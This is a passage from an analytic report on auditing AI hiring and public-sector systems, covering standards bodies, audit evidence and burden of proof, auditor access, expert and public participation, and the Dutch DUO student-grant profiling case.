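The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of harmonised standards before approving them, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

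The strongest argument for using standards bodies is that somebody has to make these duties testable. Nobody can check whether data is "sufficiently representative" without first deciding which population it should represent and how closely. If a committee refuses to decide, each provider will decide alone, with even less public scrutiny than JTC 21 receives.

However, the Commission has made it difficult for committees to take on this role. In its checklist for reviewing harmonised standards, it tells them to avoid interpreting legal requirements and to leave no room for arbitrary choices. It is hard to do both for bias, because a committee would be interpreting the law if it set a maximum gap and leaving the choice open if it didn't. The draft of prEN 18283 sets no maximum and leaves the decision to the provider.

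It would be better for the standards bodies to specify how providers must measure and document bias, and for a public authority to approve how much bias is allowed. The authority could set different limits for different uses, and would have to defend them publicly. This would be slower and need more staff, but the people choosing the limits would not be selling the product.

### When companies' own procedures become the law

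Courts can also adopt a company's interpretation in their judgments. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to regulate.

Edelman's main example was US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but did not specify what an employer had to do to comply. In response, employers created equal opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures as protection against lawsuits, and as the measures spread, they came to look like what any responsible employer would have. Employers then pointed to them in court, and judges increasingly accepted them as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without asking whether they worked.

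Harassment law shows the change. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that merely having a grievance procedure protected an employer from liability. In *Faragher* and *Ellerth* (both 1998), it gave employers a defence against some claims of harassment by supervisors. An employer could escape liability if it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and the worker had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available.

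Edelman and colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to such procedures over the period. They were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little power, and when the legal theory required judges to rule on things they could not observe directly. Both conditions would apply to a rejected applicant who challenges a CV-ranking model.

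The study covers one country and ends before employers began using machine learning in hiring. Some deference may also be deserved, because a well-run grievance procedure can stop harassment. Judges do not always defer, however. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal did not accept a human check on every match as a substitute for finding out whether the software was biased.

The AI Act's presumption of conformity partly builds deference into the law. A judge who can't examine the model could easily be reassured by the mere existence of a bias profile, as judges have been by grievance procedures. An auditor who reports only that a profile exists will make this more likely. Rerunning the tests and questioning the tolerance will give the judge better evidence.

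### A precedent from accounting

Since the late 1940s, British company law has required accounts to give a "true and fair view", and accountants have audited against that phrase even though Parliament has never defined it. The EU adopted the phrase in 1978. Directors must not approve accounts that fail to give such a view, and the auditor must state an opinion on whether the accounts give one.

The accountancy profession began to issue detailed technical standards in the 1970s, which raised the question of whether following them was enough to make accounts "true and fair". In 1983, two barristers, Leonard Hoffmann and Mary Arden, advised the profession that "true and fair" is a legal concept, much like "reasonable care", so only a court can rule on it with authority. But judges would need evidence of what competent accountants do, and readers generally expect accounts to follow the standards.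 Compliance would therefore count strongly in a company's favour without settling the matter. What satisfies the phrase could also change as practice improved, even though its meaning stayed the same.

Under British law, the general duty also takes precedence over the detailed rules. If following a rule would prevent the accounts from giving a true and fair view, the directors must depart from it and explain why. If the provider of the CV-ranking tool had a similar duty and knew that the deduction for career breaks was excluding capable women, it would have to change the deduction, or at least admit that meeting its chosen bias tolerance had not made the tool fair. Under the AI Act, the presumption of conformity leaves it mainly to the authorities to discover and prove such a problem.

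American courts have taken a similar view of auditors. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court upheld the fraud convictions of three auditors, although leading accountants had testified that the disclosures followed accepted practice. The court treated that testimony as persuasive but not conclusive, because the jury could still find that the accounts did not present the company's position fairly.

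The precedent shows that auditors can give opinions on an evaluative legal standard, and that detailed technical standards can help them without replacing the legal one. It does not show that they will always do this well. Companies seldom depart from the rules, and several British banks that needed rescuing in 2008 had recently received clean audit opinions. Accountants also have an easier task in one respect, because investors mostly want the same thing from a set of accounts. Employers and applicants can want different things from a hiring tool, so an auditor or a judge has less common practice to consult.

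### Auditors, and who might oversee them

Auditors could set the threshold themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria instead of only validating the approach a company has chosen. Their proposal concerns developers of the most capable AI models, but it also fits the CV-ranking tool. An auditor who has seen 30 such products would know that 60 per cent was unusually low.

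The main objection to letting auditors decide what the standard requires is that a strict auditor may lose its next contract. Auditors may not want the role either, and those who examine large online platforms have sometimes declined to interpret the law. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, worry instead that big accounting firms will be all too willing to define the work, and that their "standardising grip" could crush researchers' more ambitious methods and erode important parts of the Digital Services Act.

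Several proposals would create a body to oversee auditors. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) call for a permanent independent board to keep audit methods up to date. They think that technical standards written by industry lack credibility and that fixed ones go out of date too quickly. A standard written for ChatGPT at its release, they argue, would have been useless by the end of 2023. The board would also promote a stronger safety culture, give all affected groups a continuing say, and have auditors examine how a company develops AI as well as the finished product. They model the board partly on the independent bodies that oversee accounting, aviation, nuclear energy and medicines.

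Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. This non-profit body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Government approval would partly address the complaint about legitimacy. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that industry can capture regulators and the standards they enforce, and a board that relied on AI companies for its expertise would face the same risk.

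These proposals deal better with careless or overly deferential auditors than with vague laws. Manheim and colleagues distinguish technical standards for AI systems from standards for audits, and a board would mostly write the latter. It could require the CV tool's auditor to test a proper sample of recruiters and challenge the provider's reasons for choosing 60 per cent, but it could not rule that Article 13 requires 90 per cent unless legislators gave it that power.

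Illinois has made audits compulsory without settling who decides what the standard requires. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and covers catastrophic risks rather than fairness in hiring. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that developers must publish a framework and update it every year. The framework must cover how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their systems from attack and govern themselves. Developers must also have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

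The framework is the most obvious document for these auditors to audit against, and the developer writes it. A company that promised very little could then receive a better report than one that made ambitious promises and narrowly missed them. Publication reduces this problem a little, since critics can compare the frameworks of rival companies. Auditors have few outside standards to use instead. The Transparency Coalition regards the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, released in 2023, as the only generally recognized one, and it is voluntary. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, writes that the profession the statute describes does not exist.

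California has started to build a profession of independent AI auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards and procedures for these auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. California's working groups could also specify which risks a developer's framework must address and how much risk is too much. If they deal only with auditors' qualifications and methods, developers will still largely choose the standards they are audited against.

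## What evidence can show that a system is fair or transparent in use?

Suppose a regulator decides that a CV-ranking tool is transparent enough if 75 per cent of recruiters can interpret its output correctly. An auditor still has to find out how many can. The provider will probably offer a manual, a test report and a meeting with its head of product, but none of these shows what recruiters do with the scores.

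*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard techniques accountants use to gather evidence: inspecting records, watching a procedure, questioning people, asking third parties for confirmation, and repeating a procedure themselves. These techniques work well for checking whether the provider follows its own process for updating the manual. To learn how the tool treats people, an auditor also needs evidence from its outputs and its users.

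| Evidence | What it can show about the CV-ranking tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The provider has instructions and a testing procedure | Staff may not follow them |
| Interviews | How staff think the tool works and who is responsible for it | Staff may be mistaken or want to protect the company |
| Code and training data | The tool takes career breaks into account | The effect on real applicants may be hard to predict |
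| Output statistics | Women reach the shortlist less often than men | The figures do not show why |
| Behavioural tests | Adding a career break to a CV lowers its score | The auditor finds only what they think to test |
| Comprehension tests | Recruiters can say what a score means | Recruiters may be less careful at work |
| Complaints and outcomes | The tool has harmed someone in a way nobody expected | Most people never learn enough to complain |

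Documents can be the best evidence of what people considered, although they are weak evidence of how a tool behaves. An employer accused of indirect discrimination may have to explain why it rejected a less harmful alternative, and testing the software will not reveal the employer's reasons.

Statistics depend on which cases reach the auditor. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doing Audits Right?* that a sample of posts taken after moderation leaves out those the platform has already removed. Such a sample can't show how many removals were wrong. Similarly, an auditor who studies only the applicants who got interviews will miss everyone the tool wrongly rejected.

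Vadlamani and colleagues value reports from users because they can reveal failures that testers did not foresee. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence, especially in hiring, where a rejected applicant may not know that software scored her.

### Behavioural tests

In a behavioural test, the auditor feeds a system chosen inputs, or simulates its users, and examines the outputs. The main advantage is that the auditor can isolate a cause. If two CVs differ only in a career break and one scores ten points lower, the break caused the difference. Data on real applicants rarely show the cause so clearly, because people with career breaks may differ from other applicants in many other ways.

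Auditors can also test a system by changing its inputs in ways that should not affect the results. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends rewording documents without altering their meaning, shuffling the order of candidates and adding unrelated candidates. If a candidate drops from third to ninth only because the CVs were in a different order, the ranking is unreliable. The test should also match how recruiters use the tool. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model scored freelancers individually and also ranked them in groups of three, in case it judged them differently when comparing them.

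Researchers test social media platforms with automated accounts, known as sock puppets. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues ran accounts in pairs, with one as a control while the other behaved differently, for example by liking certain videos. Each account scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions. To avoid mistaking random differences for personalisation, they also ran pairs that behaved identically and measured how much their feeds differed.

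These tests can still mislead. Mosnar and colleagues used the GDPR to request TikTok's data on their accounts, and found signs that the algorithm had sometimes ignored the accounts' likes and follows. The follow button on the website did not seem to work even for ordinary users. If a test finds that following an account has little effect, the cause might therefore be the button rather than the algorithm. Their findings also changed completely when they used a different measure, which is a good reason for auditors to choose the measure in advance.

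### Is the explanation there, and is it true?

An auditor of transparency needs to check whether the company discloses an explanation, whether the explanation is accurate, whether its readers understand it, and whether it is useful to them.

Disclosure is the easiest evidence to check. Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that removes a post must tell the user which facts it relied on, whether it used automation, which law or term of service the post broke, and how to appeal. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) compares this duty with Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken". An auditor can check a notice against the list in Article 17, but under Article 86 has to decide which elements of a decision are the main ones.

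An explanation can be prominent and easy to read but false. TikTok used to tell users why it had recommended a video. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, collected these explanations with automated accounts, whose behaviour they knew exactly. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to that account. An auditor who only confirmed that explanations appeared, or asked users whether they were clear, would have missed these errors. The test does not show why the explanations were wrong or how often real users received false ones.

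An explanation can also mislead by omission. *JobMatchAI* (2026) reports that the developers of a job-matching tool checked 95 of its explanations against the factors behind each match. They found no unsupported claims, but only 67 explanations mentioned the factor that had contributed most. A similar omission breaches US law when a lender refuses credit, because the lender must give all the principal reasons, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). This is partly to stop lenders from giving an innocuous reason when the real one is discriminatory.

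### Do people understand it?

Companies can use a formula to measure how readable a text is. The best known, Flesch Reading Ease, uses only the average sentence length and the average number of syllables per word. It can identify a manual that is hard to understand because it is full of long sentences and legal jargon. But it doesn't measure accuracy, so "an eight-point gap is large" and "an eight-point gap is small" get the same score. It also ignores what readers already know and whether the text answers their questions.

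The order of information affects how well people understand an explanation, but a Flesch readability score stays the same when whole sentences are rearranged. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) reports an experiment with 122 people in which participants answered 87 per cent of questions correctly when software ordered an explanation to suit the way they had interpreted earlier ones. Three other ways of choosing the order produced scores of 64 to 73 per cent.

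Testing whether people understand an explanation means asking them questions that have right answers. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested 410 HR managers in Germany this way, using a copy of a real recruitment dashboard. The managers first saw the dashboard without explanations, then with one of three additions: the features that influenced the ranking, a "what if?" explanation of what would have changed it, or a list of the ranking criteria.

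Adding a list of criteria, a "what if?" explanation or the influential features to the dashboard raised managers' opinion of it, but mostly did not help them answer five factual questions about it. The list of criteria lowered scores at every level of self-reported AI knowledge. Among managers with moderate knowledge, the average fell from 2.68 correct answers to 2.20. The "what if?" explanation lowered the scores of the least knowledgeable managers. The only group to improve was the most knowledgeable managers who saw the influential features. Their average rose from 1.98 to 3.35, but they had started unusually low. Since everybody saw the plain dashboard first, tiredness may account for some of the declines. Even so, a provider could cite higher satisfaction as evidence of transparency when its customers understand the tool no better than before.

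Other experiments have had mixed results. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes a study of 199 people in which an interactive explanation of a university admissions algorithm improved understanding. In a loan experiment described in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people understood "what if?" explanations less well than explanations that listed the relevant factors. This casts some doubt on the Court of Justice's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet* that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. But the court was considering the person affected by a decision, while the HR managers were using a tool to judge others.

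### Can people use it?

People can understand every statement in an explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every black man would fail the US bar exam and everybody else would pass. They split 83 people into three groups and showed them eight of the model's predictions. Each group saw a different amount of accurate but mostly irrelevant information, such as the model's overall accuracy. The group that saw the most information agreed with the model 83 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the others, and trusted it more than the group that saw the least. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups.

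In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions, and those who saw a visual explanation of the AI's bias decided more fairly than those who used the AI without one. The explanation did not significantly reduce their tendency to defer to the AI, and it made the software harder to use. An auditor should therefore test whether an explanation improves people's decisions, as well as whether they can repeat what it says.

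A rejected applicant, by contrast, needs an explanation that helps her contest a wrong decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes this from recourse, which means changing your circumstances to get a better result, and finds that common explanation methods are of limited value for contesting decisions. Suppose the CV-ranking tool misreads an applicant's employment dates and misses two years of experience. An explanation could correctly state that one more year would have put her on the shortlist without revealing that the tool had missed two years she already had.

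An explanation can also be true but a poor guide to getting a decision reversed. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) scores explanations separately on whether the stated reasons are true and whether fixing exactly those problems would reverse the decision. If an applicant is rejected for lacking both a driving licence and a required certificate, an explanation that mentions only the licence is true, but she could get the licence and be rejected again.

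None of these experiments followed people through a real appeal. An auditor could come closer to that by planting errors in the data behind some test applications, giving volunteers the resulting explanations, and counting how many volunteers find the errors.

### When 16 out of 20 recruiters are right

Suppose the auditor asks 20 recruiters to interpret the tool's output, and 16 of them (80 per cent) do so correctly. This is above the regulator's threshold of 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for all recruiters runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. If the true figure were exactly 75 per cent, a sample of 20 would still produce at least 16 correct answers about 41 per cent of the time. The auditor therefore cannot tell from this sample whether the tool meets the criterion.

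The verdict then depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption (the null hypothesis) and abandons it only if the evidence would be very unlikely if the presumption were true. The table uses the conventional 5 per cent limit for "very unlikely".

| The auditor presumes that the tool | Who must prove otherwise | Result needed from 20 recruiters | Verdict if 16 are right |
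|---|---|---|---|
| meets the criterion | Whoever alleges a breach | 11 or fewer correct | Pass |
| does not meet it | The provider | 19 or 20 correct | Fail |

Any result from 12 to 18 passes under one presumption and fails under the other. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance in effect puts the burden of proof on the provider, while one who gives only limited assurance puts it on the critics.

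With so few recruiters, both presumptions often lead to the wrong result. If 85 per cent of all recruiters understood the tool, it would still fail about 82 per cent of the time when the provider had the burden of proof. If only 65 per cent understood it, it would pass about 76 per cent of the time when the burden was on its critics. Larger samples make both errors less likely. With 240 correct answers out of 300, which is also 80 per cent, the interval runs from just over 75 to 84 per cent, so the tool would pass under either presumption.

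Cen and Alur point out that the burden of proof also affects who wants to collect this evidence. A company that is presumed compliant has little reason to hand over more data, while one that must prove compliance has a reason to pay for a bigger study. Having to prove compliance could be hard on a small provider with a good product.

They find a related flaw in the rules for New York City's Local Law 144, which call for enough data to make a bias audit "statistically significant" but do not specify what the auditor should presume. A significant result can only reject a presumption, so if the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, more data will not make the result significant.

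### How much should an auditor see?

An auditor needs only recruiters and a working copy of the tool to run a comprehension test. Cen and Alur consider other evidence an auditor might examine, namely the training data, the training procedure, or the structure of the model before training. Each can provide clues, but models with the same data or structure can behave very differently, so only the finished model is direct evidence of what customers use.

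They therefore argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, so that they can submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs. This protects trade secrets and lets auditors try unusual cases and run the same test on different products. They doubt that auditors need deeper access to the model for impact ratios, if the auditors know enough about the applicants it will assess. But they do not think black-box access is always sufficient, because it doesn't show what the developers intended or how careful they were.

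*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. White-box access lets an auditor study a model's internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data and the company's own test results. Nobody can try every possible input, so black-box testers have to guess where the problems are. An auditor who never thought to test career breaks could miss the ten-point deduction, but might find it quickly in the design documents.

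Cen and Alur describe a real example from Facebook. Around 2017, its ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Outsiders could have noticed that angry posts were spreading, but would have struggled to trace this to one number in the formula.

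Companies can also adapt a system to a test they know about. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the tests and reduced emissions during them. An auditor's tests of an AI system show how it treats customers only if both get the same version. Given that condition, a model's answers are guaranteed to reflect how it behaves in practice, which is why Cen and Alur think AI is easier to test than human recruiters, who can hide their preferences. An auditor can check that the versions match by also submitting some of the test CVs through an ordinary customer's account and comparing the scores.

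An auditor of the CV-ranking tool would probably learn more from documents and earlier test results than from the model's internal calculations. Much of the case for white-box access concerns deliberate attacks and hidden capabilities, which matter more for general-purpose models. If the provider worries about leaks, the auditor can examine sensitive material in a secure room, one of the safeguards Casper and colleagues suggest.

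### Systems that keep changing

Even an auditor with full access learns only how the system behaved during the audit. Solarova and colleagues note that accountants' techniques suit systems such as ledgers, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow. Platforms continually retrain and adjust their algorithms, which is one reason auditors have found recommender systems hard to assess over a whole year.

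Mosnar and colleagues repeated experiments on TikTok more than three years after the originals. The original experiments found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but in early 2025 the strongest influence was how long a user watched a video. A faulty follow button may explain part of the difference. Adapting the old tests to the new website and running them took about nine person-months. Solarova and colleagues report that explanatory features Mousavi and colleagues had studied on TikTok had also disappeared, so an auditor could not simply repeat that test to see whether TikTok had fixed the problem.

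The effects of a tool can change even if its software stays the same. For example, if applicants start using chatbots to write their CVs, most scores might end up between 85 and 95, and recruiters might begin to treat two-point gaps as important.

Vadlamani and colleagues propose replacing a single inspection with continuous monitoring, in which auditors keep estimating the risk that a system has breached its limits. Repeated testing, like testing many subgroups, produces more false alarms. Auditors can reduce these by setting a stricter threshold for each test, but they then need larger samples to detect real problems.

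Matching the test to the change would take less work. The provider could run the same 200 CVs through the tool after every update and investigate any scores that moved by more than the stated margin. It would need to test recruiters again only when the scores, the instructions or the screen had changed, or when the recruiters' habits seemed to have shifted.

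## What do domain experts and affected people contribute to the judgement?

An auditor who reruns CVs with and without a career break can show that the break lowers an applicant's score by ten points. The test does not show whether people who have taken a break do the job any worse, whether a court would accept the employer's reasons, or what the deduction means for somebody who spent three years caring for a parent. Few auditors know enough to answer all three questions, so it makes sense to share the work with domain experts and affected people.

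### Who can answer what

| Participant | What they can judge | Example: the career-break deduction | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Which legal test applies and who must prove what | Whether the employer has to show that the deduction is necessary | Accepting a weak statistic |
| Data scientist | How large and how certain an effect is | How many more women reach the shortlist without the deduction | Treating a convenient metric as the legal test |
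| Domain expert, such as an occupational psychologist | Whether a variable or an error matters in practice | Whether skills fade during a break in this particular job | Mistaking professional habit for evidence |
| Affected people | What burdens the system imposes and what they expected of it | Why people take breaks, and whether they expected to lose points for it | Assuming that their own experience is typical |

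The lawyer has to start, because the legal test determines what the others should look for. If the employer must show that no alternative that does less harm would work, the data scientist needs to test alternatives as well as measure the gap.

Domain experts are most useful for questioning what a system predicts. American hospital software used the cost of care as a proxy for need, and someone who knew about unequal access to care could have objected before anyone ran a test. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* uses this example to warn that an audit can lend authority to a political choice about what to predict.

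The views of affected people can also be directly relevant to the legal assessment. Fairness under the GDPR depends partly on what people would reasonably expect, and asking applicants is a good way to learn what they expect. The lawyer still has to decide whether those expectations are reasonable.

### Three working procedures

Z-Inspection, a procedure that the computer scientist Roberto Zicari and colleagues published in 2021 and have used mainly on medical AI, has three phases. In the set-up phase, the team checks for conflicts of interest, agrees with the system's owner on what it will examine, and recruits people from the relevant fields. In the assessment phase, members work through scenarios of how people use the system, and each looks for problems from their own field's viewpoint. They then map these problems onto the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which gives a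 physician and an engineer a shared vocabulary. In the last phase, they discuss conflicts between the guidelines' requirements and make recommendations.

One team assessed software that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. The team considered why dispatchers might not trust the alerts and whether the software worked equally well for non-native speakers. A test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem of trust. But the team's procedure measures a system against ethical guidelines and ends in advice, so an auditor who needs a legal verdict would have to use the relevant statute instead and add a decision.

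Liu and colleagues (2022) designed *The medical algorithmic audit* for hospitals and the developers who supply them. The auditors:

1. define what the system is for and whom it could harm;
2. map how it fits into patients' care and list the ways it could fail;
3. collect the documents, data and earlier test results;
4. test it by examining its errors, comparing subgroups of patients and trying difficult inputs;
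5. rank the failures by risk and decide what to do about them, then follow up after the audit.

Some of the same researchers applied this approach to software that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The software outperformed radiologists overall but made more errors on patients with abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease. A data scientist would probably have compared patients by sex and age, since it takes medical knowledge to think of grouping them by bone disease.

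The Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit convenes independent commissions to advise on ethical questions in specific cases. It calls the resulting body of advice "algoprudence", by analogy with jurisprudence (Algorithm Audit, *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen*, 2024). Staff write up the facts and the open questions, a commission of people from different backgrounds deliberates, and the foundation publishes its write-up and the commission's advice. In 2023, one commission examined how the city of Rotterdam had selected welfare recipients for re-examination. It explained why each variable in the city's model was or was not acceptable, and recommended combining profiling with random checks.

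The reasons make such advice reusable, because an auditor who finds a similar variable in another city can ask whether the same argument applies there. Unlike a court's precedent, though, the advice is not binding, so an auditee can ignore it.

### The Dutch student-grant case

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and some have claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO), which pays the grants, used a simple algorithm to help decide whom to investigate. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm gave each student a score between 0 and 180 based on their type of education, their age and the distance between their address and their parents'. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents scored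 higher, and DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

A DUO employee then went through the list and chose whom to check. A contractor visited those students' homes or questioned their neighbours, and DUO decided whether to reclaim the money and impose a fine.

Some of the people suspected noticed a pattern long before any auditor did. One student saw that DUO had sent its accusation to 29 others in the same email, and that most of them were from ethnic minorities. His lawyer convinced a judge that he did not have to repay €10,000, according to DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023). There were signs inside the agency too. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that it was already known in 2010 that employees mainly selected vocational students with "a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for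 home visits.

In June 2023, journalists published the results of interviews with 32 lawyers who had represented accused students. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that 97 per cent of the lawyers' 376 cases involved students with ethnic minority roots. The figure was alarming but inconclusive, since students who hire a lawyer may differ from others DUO checked. The education minister stopped the selection process and ordered an investigation.

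DUO did not record its students' origins, so the accounting firm PwC had to work without that data. PwC still concluded that the selection process had been indirectly discriminatory, ministers told the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Algorithm Audit, which DUO had hired, later obtained figures from the national statistics office on the origins of groups of students, though not of individuals. In 2014, 22 per cent of the 248,650 grant recipients had a non-European migration background, meaning they or a parent had been born outside Europe. Algorithm Audit compared them with students of Dutch origin at each stage.

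| Stage in 2014 | Likelihood for students with a non-European background, relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The algorithm rated them high risk | 2.0 times |
| An employee selected them for a check | 6.2 times |
| They had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

DUO checked few students overall, so these ratios mean that it selected about 3.2 per cent of students with a non-European background and 0.5 per cent of those of Dutch origin.

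The algorithm did not use origin, but two of its three variables were proxies for it. Students with a non-European background made up 63 per cent of those in the lowest levels of vocational education and 13 per cent of those at university. They were also more likely to live close to their parents. The third variable, age, only partly offset the effect of the other two, because these students tended to be older and the algorithm gave older students fewer points.

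The 2019 figures show why an auditor should look beyond the software. The algorithm rated students with a non-European background high risk at 0.9 times the rate for students of Dutch origin, partly because it put students in an "unknown" category if it had no address for their parents, which was common for migrants from outside Europe. An auditor who tested only the algorithm might have passed it, but employees were still 3.6 times as likely to select students with a non-European background for a check.

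Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice by individual employees. The work instructions may have caused some of the disparity, for example by excluding student housing from home visits, but the study did not cover how the bias arose at this stage.

A disparity is lawful if the agency can justify it. Catching fraud is a legitimate aim, so the question was whether the three variables were suitable and necessary for it. DUO had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, regardless of their scores, and Algorithm Audit used these to test whether the variables predicted misuse. The minister's letter to parliament, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), reports that age and education predicted too little, and that distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. The minister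 concluded that the indirect discrimination had no justification, partly because the selection process was not based on validated research or properly evaluated afterwards.

DUO's best defence would have been the success rate of its home visits. Algorithm Audit's figures for 2014 imply that about 60 per cent of visits to students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17 per cent of visits to everyone else. Taken at face value, these rates suggest that employees should have visited the first group even more often.

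But the statistics do not show whether this group committed more fraud. Employees had already chosen whom to visit, the random samples were too small to compare the groups, and Algorithm Audit could not check whether the visits themselves were biased. Even so, the law requires an organisation that puts one group at a disadvantage to justify doing so, and DUO lacked the evidence.

The Dutch data protection authority reached a similar conclusion in November 2024, finding that the criteria had no objective justification and that DUO had never evaluated the algorithm (PONT Data&Privacy, *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach*, 2024). Using the algorithm was therefore discriminatory, which made the processing of students' data unlawful, according to the trade publication Computable. An expert's hunch about who might be cheating can be a reasonable starting point for such a profile,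 but it must be tested.

In October 2024, a Dutch court threw out the evidence from one student's home visit because DUO had obtained it through indirect discrimination. The minister then decided to cancel every fine and repayment that had resulted from the selection process since 2012. The decision affected an estimated 10,000 students, and Holstege and colleagues put its cost at €61 million. The minister acknowledged that some students who had deliberately cheated would also get their money back.

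Ministers told the Tweede Kamer that type of education is not a protected characteristic under the Dutch equal treatment act, although they agreed that it was an unjustified criterion in this case. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) argues that DUO also discriminated on the basis of socio-economic status. Both sides accept that the algorithm gave vocational students higher scores, so more data would not resolve the remaining legal disagreement.

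### Finding a group without data on origin

Most auditors cannot get figures from a national statistics office. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, therefore tried to find the disadvantaged group in the 2014 data without using students' origin. Their software sorted students into clusters to isolate the ones the algorithm treated most differently. In one cluster of about 35,000, the algorithm had rated half the students high risk, compared with 19 and 3 per cent in the other two clusters. Using the official figures, the researchers then estimated that 41 per cent of the students in this cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17 and 10 per cent in the others.

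Without those figures, the software would have shown only that the algorithm treated vocational students who lived near their parents more harshly, as DUO had designed it to do. Someone would still have needed to know that many of these students come from migrant families, and the researchers accept that the tool cannot establish discrimination without human experts. A teacher at a vocational college could probably have told them about the students' backgrounds, as could the student who read the list of email addresses.

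### How well do non-experts audit?

People harmed by a system know something about it that others don't. It is less obvious what members of the public with no such experience can add. In *Beyond Bias Detection* (*Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*), Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested this with volunteers they recruited online. They report 110 participants in their summary but 130 in their description of the sample.

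Participants first watched a short video on AI bias and had to answer two questions about it correctly. They next saw a worked example in which a fictional social worker assessed a hiring algorithm. Each participant then read descriptions of up to three government systems from a set of 13, which included tools for allocating housing and detecting immigration fraud. For each one, they said what the system might overlook, how risky a mistake would be, which groups it might harm, and which group its designers should prioritise.

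The participants did rate some systems as riskier than others. On a five-point scale, they gave immigration fraud detection an average risk of 4.33 and a tool for optimising renewable energy 3.20. Their ratings also rose with the severity the researchers had assigned to each system, but only by 0.14 points per step. Moving from the mildest to the most severe level would raise the average rating by little more than half a point.

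They were worse at identifying who might be harmed. In 81.5 per cent of cases they named at least one group the researchers expected, but this is fairly easy when people choose from a list. On average, they found about half of the expected groups. They usually recognised race and national origin when these were relevant, but found gender only 50 per cent of the time, age 43 per cent and parental status 29 per cent. A panel like this could easily overlook the effect of a career-break deduction on mothers.

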